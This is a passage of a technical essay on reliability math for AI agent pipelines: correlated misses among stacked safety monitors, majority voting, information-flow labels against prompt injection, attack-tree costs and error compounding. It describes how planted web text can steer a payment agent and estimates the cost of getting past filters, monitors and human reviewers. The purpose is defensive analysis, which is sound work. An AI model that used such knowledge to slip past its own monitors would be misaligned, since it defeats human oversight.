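Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the others too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a version for components with different failure rates, in which the common cause accounts for a fraction β of the strongest component's failures. For a stack of monitors, let c = β × min(m₁, …, mₖ) be the chance of a common failure. The joint miss rate is then

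J = c + (1 − c) × [(m₁ − c)/(1 − c)] × … × [(mₖ − c)/(1 − c)]

All the monitors can miss a case either because a common cause defeats them all or because each misses it independently. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of cases, and the common cause accounts for 10% of each monitor's misses (β). The common cause then defeats all three in 1% of cases (c), and their joint miss rate (J) is 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Adding more monitors that share the same cause can't bring J below 1%.

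Fitting this formula to Yang's two judges gives a β of about 46% and a c of 4.8%. If the common cause also affects a third judge, which misses 17% on its own, the formula predicts that all three will miss 4.9% of cases together. Yang counted 26 such cases, or 4.6%. But the rule layer and one judge missed only 1.3% together, so most of what causes the judges to miss cases doesn't affect the rules. A single β for the whole stack would hide this difference.

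### Majority votes

A vote needs something to count the answers, and that component can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* expresses the failure rate of a three-model vote as

F = v + (1 − v) × Φ

where v is the chance that the voter fails and Φ is the chance that at least two models fail. F can't be lower than v, however good the models are. A stack of monitors has a similar floor. If the program that receives the alarms fails to block 0.5% of the actions it should stop, at least 0.5% of harmful actions get through.

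The study used three models to read the hazard codes of nine chemical substances, ten times each. It estimated these failure rates for an assumed mix of substances, with a voter that fails 0.1% of the time:

| Configuration | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle model alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Worst model alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the separate models | 3.6% to 6.2% |
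| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected against the worst model but didn't clearly beat the best one, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the calculated range would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Raising β from 0 to 1 had a much smaller effect, increasing the upper end of the range from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best model rarely fails and so has few failures in common with the others.

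In the test runs, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. The uncorrected failure occurred after a server error removed one model's answer, so the remaining two had to agree. Developers should therefore test what the voter does when an answer is missing.

Nine substances are too few for firm conclusions. Repeated runs on the same substance aren't independent. When the researchers counted each substance as a single test, the estimates for the vote and the best model overlapped widely.

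*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, extra voters can do harm because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on an input that most possible versions get wrong.

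At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one. A stack of monitors doesn't have this problem with harmful actions, because one correct alarm is enough to block them.

### Errors that models share

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models' errors often overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models that shared a developer or base architecture, and for more accurate models. More accurate judges may therefore be less independent. This evidence is indirect for monitors that only allow or block an action. When two such monitors both miss a harmful action, they always give the same wrong verdict, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same case.

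*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another. The panel carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and didn't meaningfully beat its best member. This number describes a vote, so it isn't directly comparable with Yang's equivalent layers. A larger panel wouldn't help much, because if every pair of n votes has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, by a standard formula. With nine votes and a ρ of 0.39, this is about 2.2, and adding more votes can't raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

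Choosing a different kind of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of general language models were correlated with those of models sold specifically for making such judgments. The study lists possible causes, such as shared training and overly literal reading, but its data can't show which of them are responsible.

Developers can't reliably find shared errors by tracking how often their monitors disagree, because a case that every monitor misses produces no disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating error rates without correct labels typically assume independent errors, so they fail when models share errors. Developers therefore need labelled harmful cases. If at least one monitor catches each of about 3,000 such cases, they can conclude with 95% confidence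 that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%.

### False alarms add up

When a single alarm is enough to block an action, adding a monitor can't raise the joint miss rate, but it can't lower the false-alarm rate either. A harmless action gets through only if every monitor allows it, as in a chain where every step must hold, so the stack's false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the monitors' rates. Ten monitors that each block 1% of harmless actions may together block up to 10%, or 9.6% if their false alarms are independent.

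When two monitors raise false alarms on the same actions, the pair blocks fewer harmless actions than the sum of their separate counts. On 246 harmless actions in Yang's data, the rule layer and one of the judges each raised 17 false alarms. Six were on the same actions, so the pair blocked 28, or 11.4%. The rule layer shared at most one false alarm with each of the other four judges, so the totals for those pairs were close to the full sum.

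False alarms matter most when harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the rates above hold in practice, the pair would raise about 114 false alarms for every harmful action it encounters, compared with 69 for the judge alone.

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one monitor to agree, but this lets more harmful actions through. Suppose three independent monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and block 5% of harmless ones:

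| Block the action if | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor raises an alarm | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two do | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three do | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The alternative is to make each monitor less sensitive, so that the false-alarm rates add up to an acceptable total. Suppose a company will accept false alarms on 2% of harmless actions, and a single judge that meets this limit misses 10% of harmful ones. To use two judges, the company might limit each to 1%, which could raise each judge's miss rate to 15%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 2.3% of harmful actions. If their misses overlapped as much as those of Yang's two judges, the pair would miss about 8.2%, only slightly less than the single judge. If the stricter limit raised each judge's miss rate to 18%, the pair would miss 10.4% with the same overlap, more than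 the single judge.

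## Taking the weakest link: trust labels, attackers and integrity levels

The weakest-link rule gives only the most optimistic figure possible for a chain's failure rate. Engineers also apply it to labels that show how far to trust data, to the resources an attack requires, and to the safety ratings of industrial equipment. The rule gives a guarantee for labels, is right for attacks when breaking one step is enough, and sets only one of the two limits that an equipment design has to meet.

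### Labels on data

An agent that reads web pages or email is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material and the model follows them. Monitors catch some of these attacks, but the attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Information-flow control instead tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any risky action that untrusted data could have influenced.

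Kenneth Biba's integrity model, developed in the 1970s, gives every program and file a level of trustworthiness. In one version, a program may read any file, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy file it has read. It can't write to any file above its current level. An output's level is therefore never higher than that of the least trusted input. If the levels form a single scale, the output's level is the minimum of the levels involved.

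Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model also covers labels that don't form a single scale. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that list who may read a document. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Neither label is stricter, so there is no minimum. A summary of both documents can't keep either label, because Ann may not read the second document and Dan may not read the first. Only Bob and Carol may read the summary.

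The operation that gives this answer is the meet, written a ∧ b. If stricter labels are lower in the order, the meet is the highest label that is at or below both a and b:

- a ∧ b ≤ a and a ∧ b ≤ b.
- If c ≤ a and c ≤ b, then c ≤ a ∧ b.

The first condition makes the meet safe, and the second keeps it from being stricter than necessary. A label that allowed only Carol to read the summary would satisfy the first condition but not the second, so it would not be the meet. On a single scale, the meet is the minimum. Many papers, including that of Costa and colleagues, put the strictest label at the top instead and call the same operation a join.

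The meet can be stricter than every label it combines. Combining a trusted secret with an untrusted public web page gives data that is both untrusted and secret, although neither input was both. A pipeline with such labels may therefore have no single weakest step to fix.

### From a web page to a blocked payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The agent doesn't have the account number, so it looks on the supplier's website, where an attacker has planted a false one.

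1. The user's request is trusted, so the planning model starts with a trusted label.
2. The web tool returns the page with an untrusted label, as it does for everything from the public web.
3. The model reads the page together with the request. Trusted ∧ untrusted is untrusted, so everything the model writes from then on is untrusted, including its decision to pay.
4. The payment tool accepts only trusted calls. An ordinary program compares the labels and blocks the payment.

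The outcome is the same whether the planted text is clumsy or convincing, because the check doesn't depend on the model detecting it. The program uses the labels of all the model's inputs because it can't determine exactly which ones influenced the output. This makes the label a worst-case bound, which holds even if an attacker chooses the page. The drawback is that the program also blocks the payment when the page contains no planted text.

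The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the user, the planning model's instructions and the tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. A model that has read only trusted data can still pay the wrong amount. For secrets, Costa and colleagues guarantee only that the agent doesn't pass them on directly. Someone who can see the order of the agent's tool calls may still infer something about the secrets.

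### What labels cost an agent

In a simple agent, one untrusted email lowers the label of the whole conversation. Costa and colleagues built FIDES to limit this. It stores untrusted tool results in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names. To forward an email, the planner passes the variable's name to the messaging tool. To summarize the email, it calls a second, quarantined model that can't use tools, and the summary goes into another variable. An attacker may still distort the summary, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient remain trusted.

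Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Using GPT-4o without label checks, they counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent and 21 on FIDES. With the checks on, they counted none for either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded such cases because the checks had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text.

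The checks made the agents less useful. These are the shares of tasks they completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Most travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted data, so the checks didn't lower the basic agent's completion rate there, but FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks. Both models date from 2024, so the loss in completed tasks is probably smaller with current ones.

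CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes it as isolating control flow from data flow, so outside data can fill in the blanks of a plan but can't change its steps. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that FIDES is more flexible, because its planner can read a variable and take on an untrusted label as a result. They put the loss of completed tasks from such defenses at up to 30% on AgentDojo. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, cite a test on another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks where the right plan depends on what the agent finds along the way.

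### Combining permissions and budgets

When one agent hands work to another, their permissions have to be combined too. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the second agent the stricter of the two security profiles, only the tools that both agents may use, and the smaller of the two budgets. A person must approve an action if either agent's rules require it. Tripathi and colleagues prove that this combination is the least restrictive one that respects both agents' limits, which is the defining property of a meet. Their security profiles form a single scale from low to very high. They leave for future work profiles that can't be ranked against each other, such as one designed for safety and another for privacy.

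They compared their system with conventional access control on 1,936 actions, 842 of which broke a policy:

| | Conventional access control | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-breaking actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Harmless actions stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The team built the test set itself, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The 44 policy-breaking actions that got through don't contradict the proof, because Tripathi and colleagues trace them to wrong or missing information, such as misclassified documents and out-of-date records about a service. Their bound separates the two sources of risk:

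P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(context is wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given that the context is right)

The context here is all the information the system has about the action, including its labels. Correct rules make the last term zero, but the other term is an ordinary error rate. If the context is wrong for 1% of actions, the system may allow an unsafe action up to 1% of the time. When several components supply labels, their error rates add up.

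Taking the smaller budget is also not enough when agents work in parallel. Suppose an agent with $10 left calls three others, each with a cap of $10. Each call passes the test, but together the three could spend $30. Tripathi and colleagues also require that the budgets of all the called agents, plus whatever the caller keeps, add up to no more than the caller had left. Budgets need this sum because spending uses them up, but a meet is enough for permissions, which can be used repeatedly.

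### Raising a label again

The main objection to labels is that they only get worse. An agent that works for long enough will eventually read something untrusted, and after that it can't do anything important. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe.

The usual response is to add a checked step that can raise a trust label, which is called endorsement, or relax a secrecy label, which is called declassification. FIDES, for example, can ask its quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A policy may let the planner use the answer because an attacker can influence only one bit of information, which is too little to carry instructions. This is suitable only when either answer would be acceptable, since one bit is enough to do harm if it decides whether a payment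 goes out. Costa and colleagues didn't need this feature for their AgentDojo tests.

A person can also act as the release step. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that has access to the labels and policies and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

This reduced interruptions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the successful AgentDojo tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, it finished 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES, 35.5% for a basic agent with labels and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action. Labels therefore save work compared with constant human approval. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people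 would catch every malicious request, but they warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without looking.

One endorsement also gives the user one chance to notice an attack, rather than the ten chances that ten approvals would give. Suppose a user wrongly endorses 2% of malicious emails. An attacker who sends 50 of them has a 63.6% chance of getting at least one endorsed if the mistakes are independent, and the union bound allows up to 100%. Once a pipeline has a release step, that step's error rate limits what the pipeline can guarantee.

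PerMIT, a memory system for agents, narrows each release by having the user, or a model acting as verifier, confirm the exact text displayed for use with one named tool. Jiang, Bai and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that untrusted text from memory can reach a sensitive tool only after such a confirmation. The proofs don't guarantee that the decision to confirm is right, so a confirmed account number may still belong to a thief.

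### The cheapest way in

An attacker who needs to break only one step of a pipeline will choose the one that takes the least effort. If breaking step k takes effort aₖ, the attack takes min(a₁, …, aₙ). If the attacker has to break every step, as with a stack of monitors, and each takes separate effort, the total is a₁ + … + aₙ.

The guarantees are reversed for failure rates, because a defender wants a high attack cost but a low failure rate. A chain's failure rate is at most the sum of its components' rates, and a stack's is at most the lowest of its components' rates.

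Security engineers describe mixed cases with attack trees. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the basic steps are the leaves. At an OR node, any one branch is enough. At an AND node, the attacker needs all of them. The cheapest attack costs

cost(goal) = min over S of (the sum of the costs of the steps in S)

where S ranges over every set of steps that achieves the goal. If no step appears twice in the tree, we can calculate this from the leaves upward, taking the minimum at each OR node and the sum at each AND node. Shortest-path algorithms use the same pair of operations, as Friedrichs and Lenzen (2015) explain in *Parallel Metric Tree Embedding based on an Algebraic View on Moore-Bellman-Ford*.

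Suppose a criminal wants an agent to make a fraudulent payment. Stealing an employee's password costs $3,000. The alternative is to plant text on a web page for $50, get it past a filter for $400 and fool a human reviewer for $2,000, which is cheaper at $2,450 in total. Improving the filter raises the cost of an attack until getting past the filter costs $950. Beyond that, the criminal would steal the password, so further improvements to the filter add nothing. A label check that closes the web route completely would also raise the cost only to $3,000.

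Other attack-tree metrics use the same structure with different operations:

| Metric | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Minimum | Sum |
| Lowest skill level needed | Minimum | Maximum |
| Shortest time, with steps done in parallel | Minimum | Maximum |
| Best chance of success on one route, with independent steps | Maximum | Product |

The skill needed at an AND node is the maximum across its steps, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can also manage the easier ones. The same may be true of cost, since an attacker who can fool several monitors with a single prompt doesn't pay for each one separately. If three monitors cost $400, $900 and $2,000 to defeat individually, defeating all three could cost anywhere from $2,000 to $3,300. Without evidence that the monitors need different attacks, the defender can count on only $2,000.

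The cost of attacking the cheapest step is a safe assumption about what an attacker will spend to break a chain, because one who doesn't know which step is cheapest will spend at least that much. But the weakest step's figure can understate the chance of success when the attacker can try more than one step. Suppose breaking any one of three steps is enough, and an attack on each works 10% of the time. An attacker who can try all three succeeds 27.1% of the time if the outcomes are independent, and up to 30% if they aren't.

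### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, rates safety functions from level 1 to level 4. For functions that are rarely called on, such as an emergency shutdown, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
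| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

A shutdown function typically has a sensor, a controller and a valve in series. Under the standard's usual method for checking the hardware design, the element with the lowest level caps the level of the whole series. The function must also pass a test on its total probability of failure, which designers following the standard's guidance calculate by adding the probabilities for the sensor, the controller and the valve.

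If each of the three elements fails with probability 0.005, each is in the range for level 2, so the cap allows level 2. But the sum is 0.015, so the function only qualifies for level 1. Assuming independence lowers the figure only to 0.0149, which is still in the range for level 1. To reach level 2, the designer has to bring the sum below 0.01.

The sum can never be smaller than its largest part, but the cap is still used because the calculated probabilities leave things out. They mainly describe random hardware failures, and they may rest on optimistic data. The cap reflects how many of an element's failures are harmless or detected, and how much redundancy it has.

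The standard treats design mistakes, including software faults, separately. It rates how rigorously developers avoided them on another scale from 1 to 4, called systematic capability, and the lowest-rated element again limits a series. Two redundant elements with the same rating can together be rated one level higher, but only if they are sufficiently independent. This is much more cautious than multiplying their failure probabilities. Two independent elements that each fail with probability 0.005 would fail together with probability 0.000025, which is in the range for level 4, two levels above either element. A language model's errors come from its design and training instead of wear, so the one-level increase is the better precedent for a pair of AI monitors.

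### Product or minimum in trust networks

People who have never met may rely on a chain of recommendations. Richters and Peixoto (2010), in *Trust transitivity in social networks*, treat trust as a probability and multiply it along the chain. In one of their examples, Alice trusts Dave completely, Dave trusts Chuck at 0.9, and Chuck trusts Bob at 0.6. Alice's trust in Bob along this path is 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, whereas taking the weakest link would give 0.6.

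The product and the minimum differ far more on long chains. For 20 links at 0.9, the product is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.9. Richters and Peixoto show that in a very large network where each person knows only a few others, the average product falls to zero unless some links carry complete trust. The minimum avoids this because it ignores the chain's length. It therefore ranks a chain of three links at 0.85 above a single link at 0.8, even though the product for the three links is 0.61.

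The right rule depends on what the numbers measure. *Using Social Information for Flow Allocation in MANETs* (Clark, Pande and colleagues, 2013) estimates trust in wireless devices partly from how often each one forwards packets correctly. Numbers like these are success rates, so multiplying them is right if the devices fail independently, and the minimum gives only the best case. The minimum is right for a scale that records what kind of check someone made, such as seeing a passport or only receiving an email, because stronger checks elsewhere in the chain don't make up for a weak one.

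Taking the most favorable path also overstates trust. Alice trusts Chuck directly at only 0.3, which would put her trust in Bob at 0.18, but the path through Dave leaves out that low direct rating. Richters and Peixoto propose averaging the opinions of everyone who knows Bob directly, weighted by how much Alice trusts each of them, which gives about 0.4.

Both rules assume that trust passes along a chain. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* that how far it does depends on the setting and the people involved. Alice may trust Dave to repair her computer without trusting his opinion of Chuck. Similarly, a model that writes reliable code may be a poor judge of another model's code.

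## When a step's error rate depends on what came before

A component's failure rate in testing may not hold in a pipeline, because earlier steps determine its inputs. Researchers developed the theory of this problem in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions.

### How one error leads to more

Suppose a model learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings show the road almost entirely from there. The model may copy the driver well on those views. But after one mistake the car is at the edge of the lane, where the model has had little training, so it is more likely to make another.

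Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the share of the expert's situations in which the model chooses a different action. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost, then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

This is because a model that starts from the same place as the expert encounters only situations the expert would also encounter, until the two first disagree. By the union bound, they therefore disagree at some point with probability at most Tε. From then on, the model can lose at most 1 per step, or T in total. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

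With 100 steps and a tested error rate ε of 1% per step, a developer who adds the rates expects one error per run. If every step after the first error is also wrong, step t is correct only if no error has occurred by that point, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of errors is then the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over all 100 steps, or about 37.

In an all-must-hold chain, only the first error counts, so clean-prefix rates are enough. The number of errors matters when each one does separate harm, as when an agent sends 100 letters to different customers. The expected number of errors is exactly the sum of the marginal error rates, which average 37% per step here, compared with the 1% measured in a test on the expert's situations.

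The total can grow this way even when later errors aren't certain. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula given there corresponds to an error that persists until a second error cancels it, and it gives about 29 errors for the same T and ε.

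### Training on the model's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer trains a model on the expert's recordings, lets it act, and asks the expert for the right action in every situation the model reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, trains the model again and repeats the process. The model in the driving example would learn to steer back from the edge of the lane.

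Under this method, the relevant bound is

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate in situations that the model itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, then 100 steps with an ε of 1% add at most 3 to the total. But if a wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic bound returns. DAgger can teach a model to recover from a wrong turn, but it can't help an agent take back an email.

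*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a system that retrieves passages one at a time and adds each to its next query. A wrong passage stays in every later query, so the system trains on queries that contain wrong passages it retrieved itself.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that training on the expert's recordings alone can avoid the quadratic growth. The result requires a type of model that can represent the expert exactly, and training with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. If the total penalty for a run is capped and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the length of the run.

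This is consistent with the earlier theorem, because Foster and colleagues bound the difference between whole runs, whereas Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate per step. A developer who knows only the rate per step still can't rule out quadratic growth, because it occurs in some problems.

The benefit also depends on whether the model can represent its target exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied models that can't, such as a small language model imitating a large one. Standard training can then produce a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even if a much better model of the same type exists. They proved that no training method based on a sum of separate losses for each token can fully avoid this.

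Another condition is that the expert doesn't make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that acts randomly a fraction η of the time. To perform as well as the expert would without those mistakes, a model that learns only from recordings needs a number of recordings that grows like (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. When η is 5%, this factor is about 170 at 100 steps and 140 billion at 500. If the model can instead ask the same unreliable expert about situations from its own runs, the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with T.

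### Wrong answers in a model's context

A language model reads its own earlier answers as part of its input, so its errors can affect what it does next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the researchers counted only new errors.

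Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. When the history was entirely correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, the models made more new errors, and larger models were no less affected.

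Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For other models, removing old answers from the context reduced it, but asking the model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only went up by 1 stayed accurate where the running total had not.

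### Errors that grow along the way

Some errors have a size, as when a payment is off by a few dollars. Suppose a step multiplies the error in its input by at most L (its gain) and adds at most e of its own (its offset). If the input is off by x, the output is off by at most Lx + e.

If three steps each have a gain of 3 and an offset of 0.01, and the initial input is correct, the error is at most 0.01 after the first step, 3 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 after the second and 3 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.13 after the third. Adding the offsets gives only 0.03, which would be the correct bound if every gain were 1.

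No rule can calculate the total from the offsets alone, but the pair (L, e) contains enough information. A step with (L₁, e₁) followed by one with (L₂, e₂) acts like a single step with

(L₁L₂, L₂e₁ + e₂)

This operation is associative, so the grouping doesn't matter. In the example, the first two steps combine to (9, 0.04), and combining that pair with the third gives (27, 0.13). Combining the last two steps first gives the same result. One team can therefore work out the pair for its part of a pipeline and pass it to another team.

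The order of the steps matters. Suppose step A has a gain of 3 and an offset of 0.01, and step B has a gain of 0.5 and an offset of 0.02. The final error is at most 0.025 if A comes first and at most 0.07 if B comes first, because in the second case A triples B's error.

In a long pipeline, small differences in gain have a large effect. With an offset of 0.01 at every step, the limits after 100 steps are:

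| Gain of each step | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1,378 |

The same pair works for failure probabilities. Suppose a step's output is wrong with probability c if its input is correct and d if its input is wrong. If the input is wrong with probability w, the output is wrong with probability

c(1 − w) + dw = c + (d − c)w

The step therefore has a gain of d − c and an offset of c. In the imitation example, where every step after the first error is also wrong, the pair (gain, offset) is (0.99, 0.01). A step that repairs half of the wrong drafts it receives and spoils 2% of the correct ones has the pair (0.48, 0.02). In both cases, two rates per step are enough to calculate the risk for the whole pipeline, but one is not.

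To measure d, a developer has to test the step on wrong inputs, which component tests often leave out. The calculation assumes that all wrong inputs are equally harmful. If a model handles a missing date well but not a false one, the developer needs a separate rate for each.

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a similar idea to estimate which agents in a completed run were wrong. For each message between agents, their program estimates how the message changes the receiver's risk if the sender was right and how it changes that risk if the sender was wrong. The second effect can be negative, because a receiver sometimes notices and corrects an error.

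They measured how well the estimates ranked wrong final answers above correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored about 0.05 higher on average than one that used only the final agent's role and answer. But the smallest model's scores on medical questions were close to chance, so the estimates can help people choose which runs to review but can't support a guarantee.

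How much a step amplifies earlier errors can be hard to predict from separate tests. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies physical systems in which small disturbances die out, both without any control and under an expert's control. It proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic model imitating the expert can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. Recordings of the expert don't show how the system responds to actions the expert never took, so the model's corrections may make the system unstable.

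Simchowitz and colleagues found that the problem shrinks if the model commits to several actions at a time or if the recordings cover a wider range of situations. They note that for discrete choices, such as words, the error grows at most polynomially.

### Planted errors in a financial pipeline

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed individual errors through a pipeline of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output.

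Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Then they looked for the errors in every agent's output, using both a GPT-4o judge that didn't have the correct figures and a simple program that did.

| Output checked | Found by the judge | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
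|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The errors became harder to find because the agents changed their form. A checker can easily compare a wrong cost figure with a filing. Once the analyst has used that figure to calculate a growth rate, the checker has to reverse the calculation, and the writer may then add a plausible explanation for the growth. The judge missed 28% of errors in raw figures but 49% in the final report, so a developer who tested it only on raw figures would underestimate its miss rate in the report.

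In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar built the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report. A check after the last agent left 58.4%. Putting the same check at each of the three handoffs, and passing its corrections to the next agent, left 16.2%.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method. Their comparison doesn't isolate timing, though, because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so a final check that could send a report back might have removed many more errors.

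The checks at the handoffs also had access to the correct figures, which many real pipelines lack. Only one in 266 interventions rejected a correct value, but in about a third of them the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. Ratings of the reports' internal consistency fell from 4.44 out of 5 with the end check to 3.93 with the handoff checks, although the rater couldn't see which figures were true. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 20% to 68.6%.

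### Why the product formula failed

The checks at the three handoffs missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Singh and Pawar multiply these rates to predict that 10.6% of errors would get past all three checks, but the measured figure was 16.2%. They attribute the difference to rounding and changes of format that hid some errors from the program.

Their own data indicate a larger problem. If the formula were right, the three checks together would have caught 89.4% of the errors, but they caught 76.9%. The first check alone caught 75.4%, so the other two added only 1.5 percentage points. The first check had already caught almost every error that the second detected.

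Singh and Pawar write that an error that gets past the first check has a 48.3% chance of getting past the second. That can't be right, because the second and third checks together let through 23.1/24.6, or about 94%, of the errors that the first one missed, so the second alone must let through at least that share. As with stacked monitors that tend to miss the same cases, multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if each rate is measured on the errors that the earlier checks missed.

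The prediction would have been further off if some errors hadn't disappeared without any checks. About 23.1% of the errors escaped all three checks. If 60.7% of those survived to the report, as in the pipeline without checks, the result would be 14.0%, fairly close to the measured 16.2%. This calculation is rough because some errors survived even after a check had caught them. Still, it means Singh and Pawar's forecast for longer pipelines, which uses the product, has little support.

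The experiment covers only numerical errors in finance, and Singh and Pawar didn't test changes of less than 15% to dollar amounts. Still, it gives a good reason to check information before an agent transforms it. The first check provided nearly all of the benefit because it could compare each figure directly with its source.

### Contracts between components

A developer can prevent some of these problems by writing contracts like those for the care-home robot. The contracts fit together if each component's guarantee about its output implies the next component's assumption about its input.

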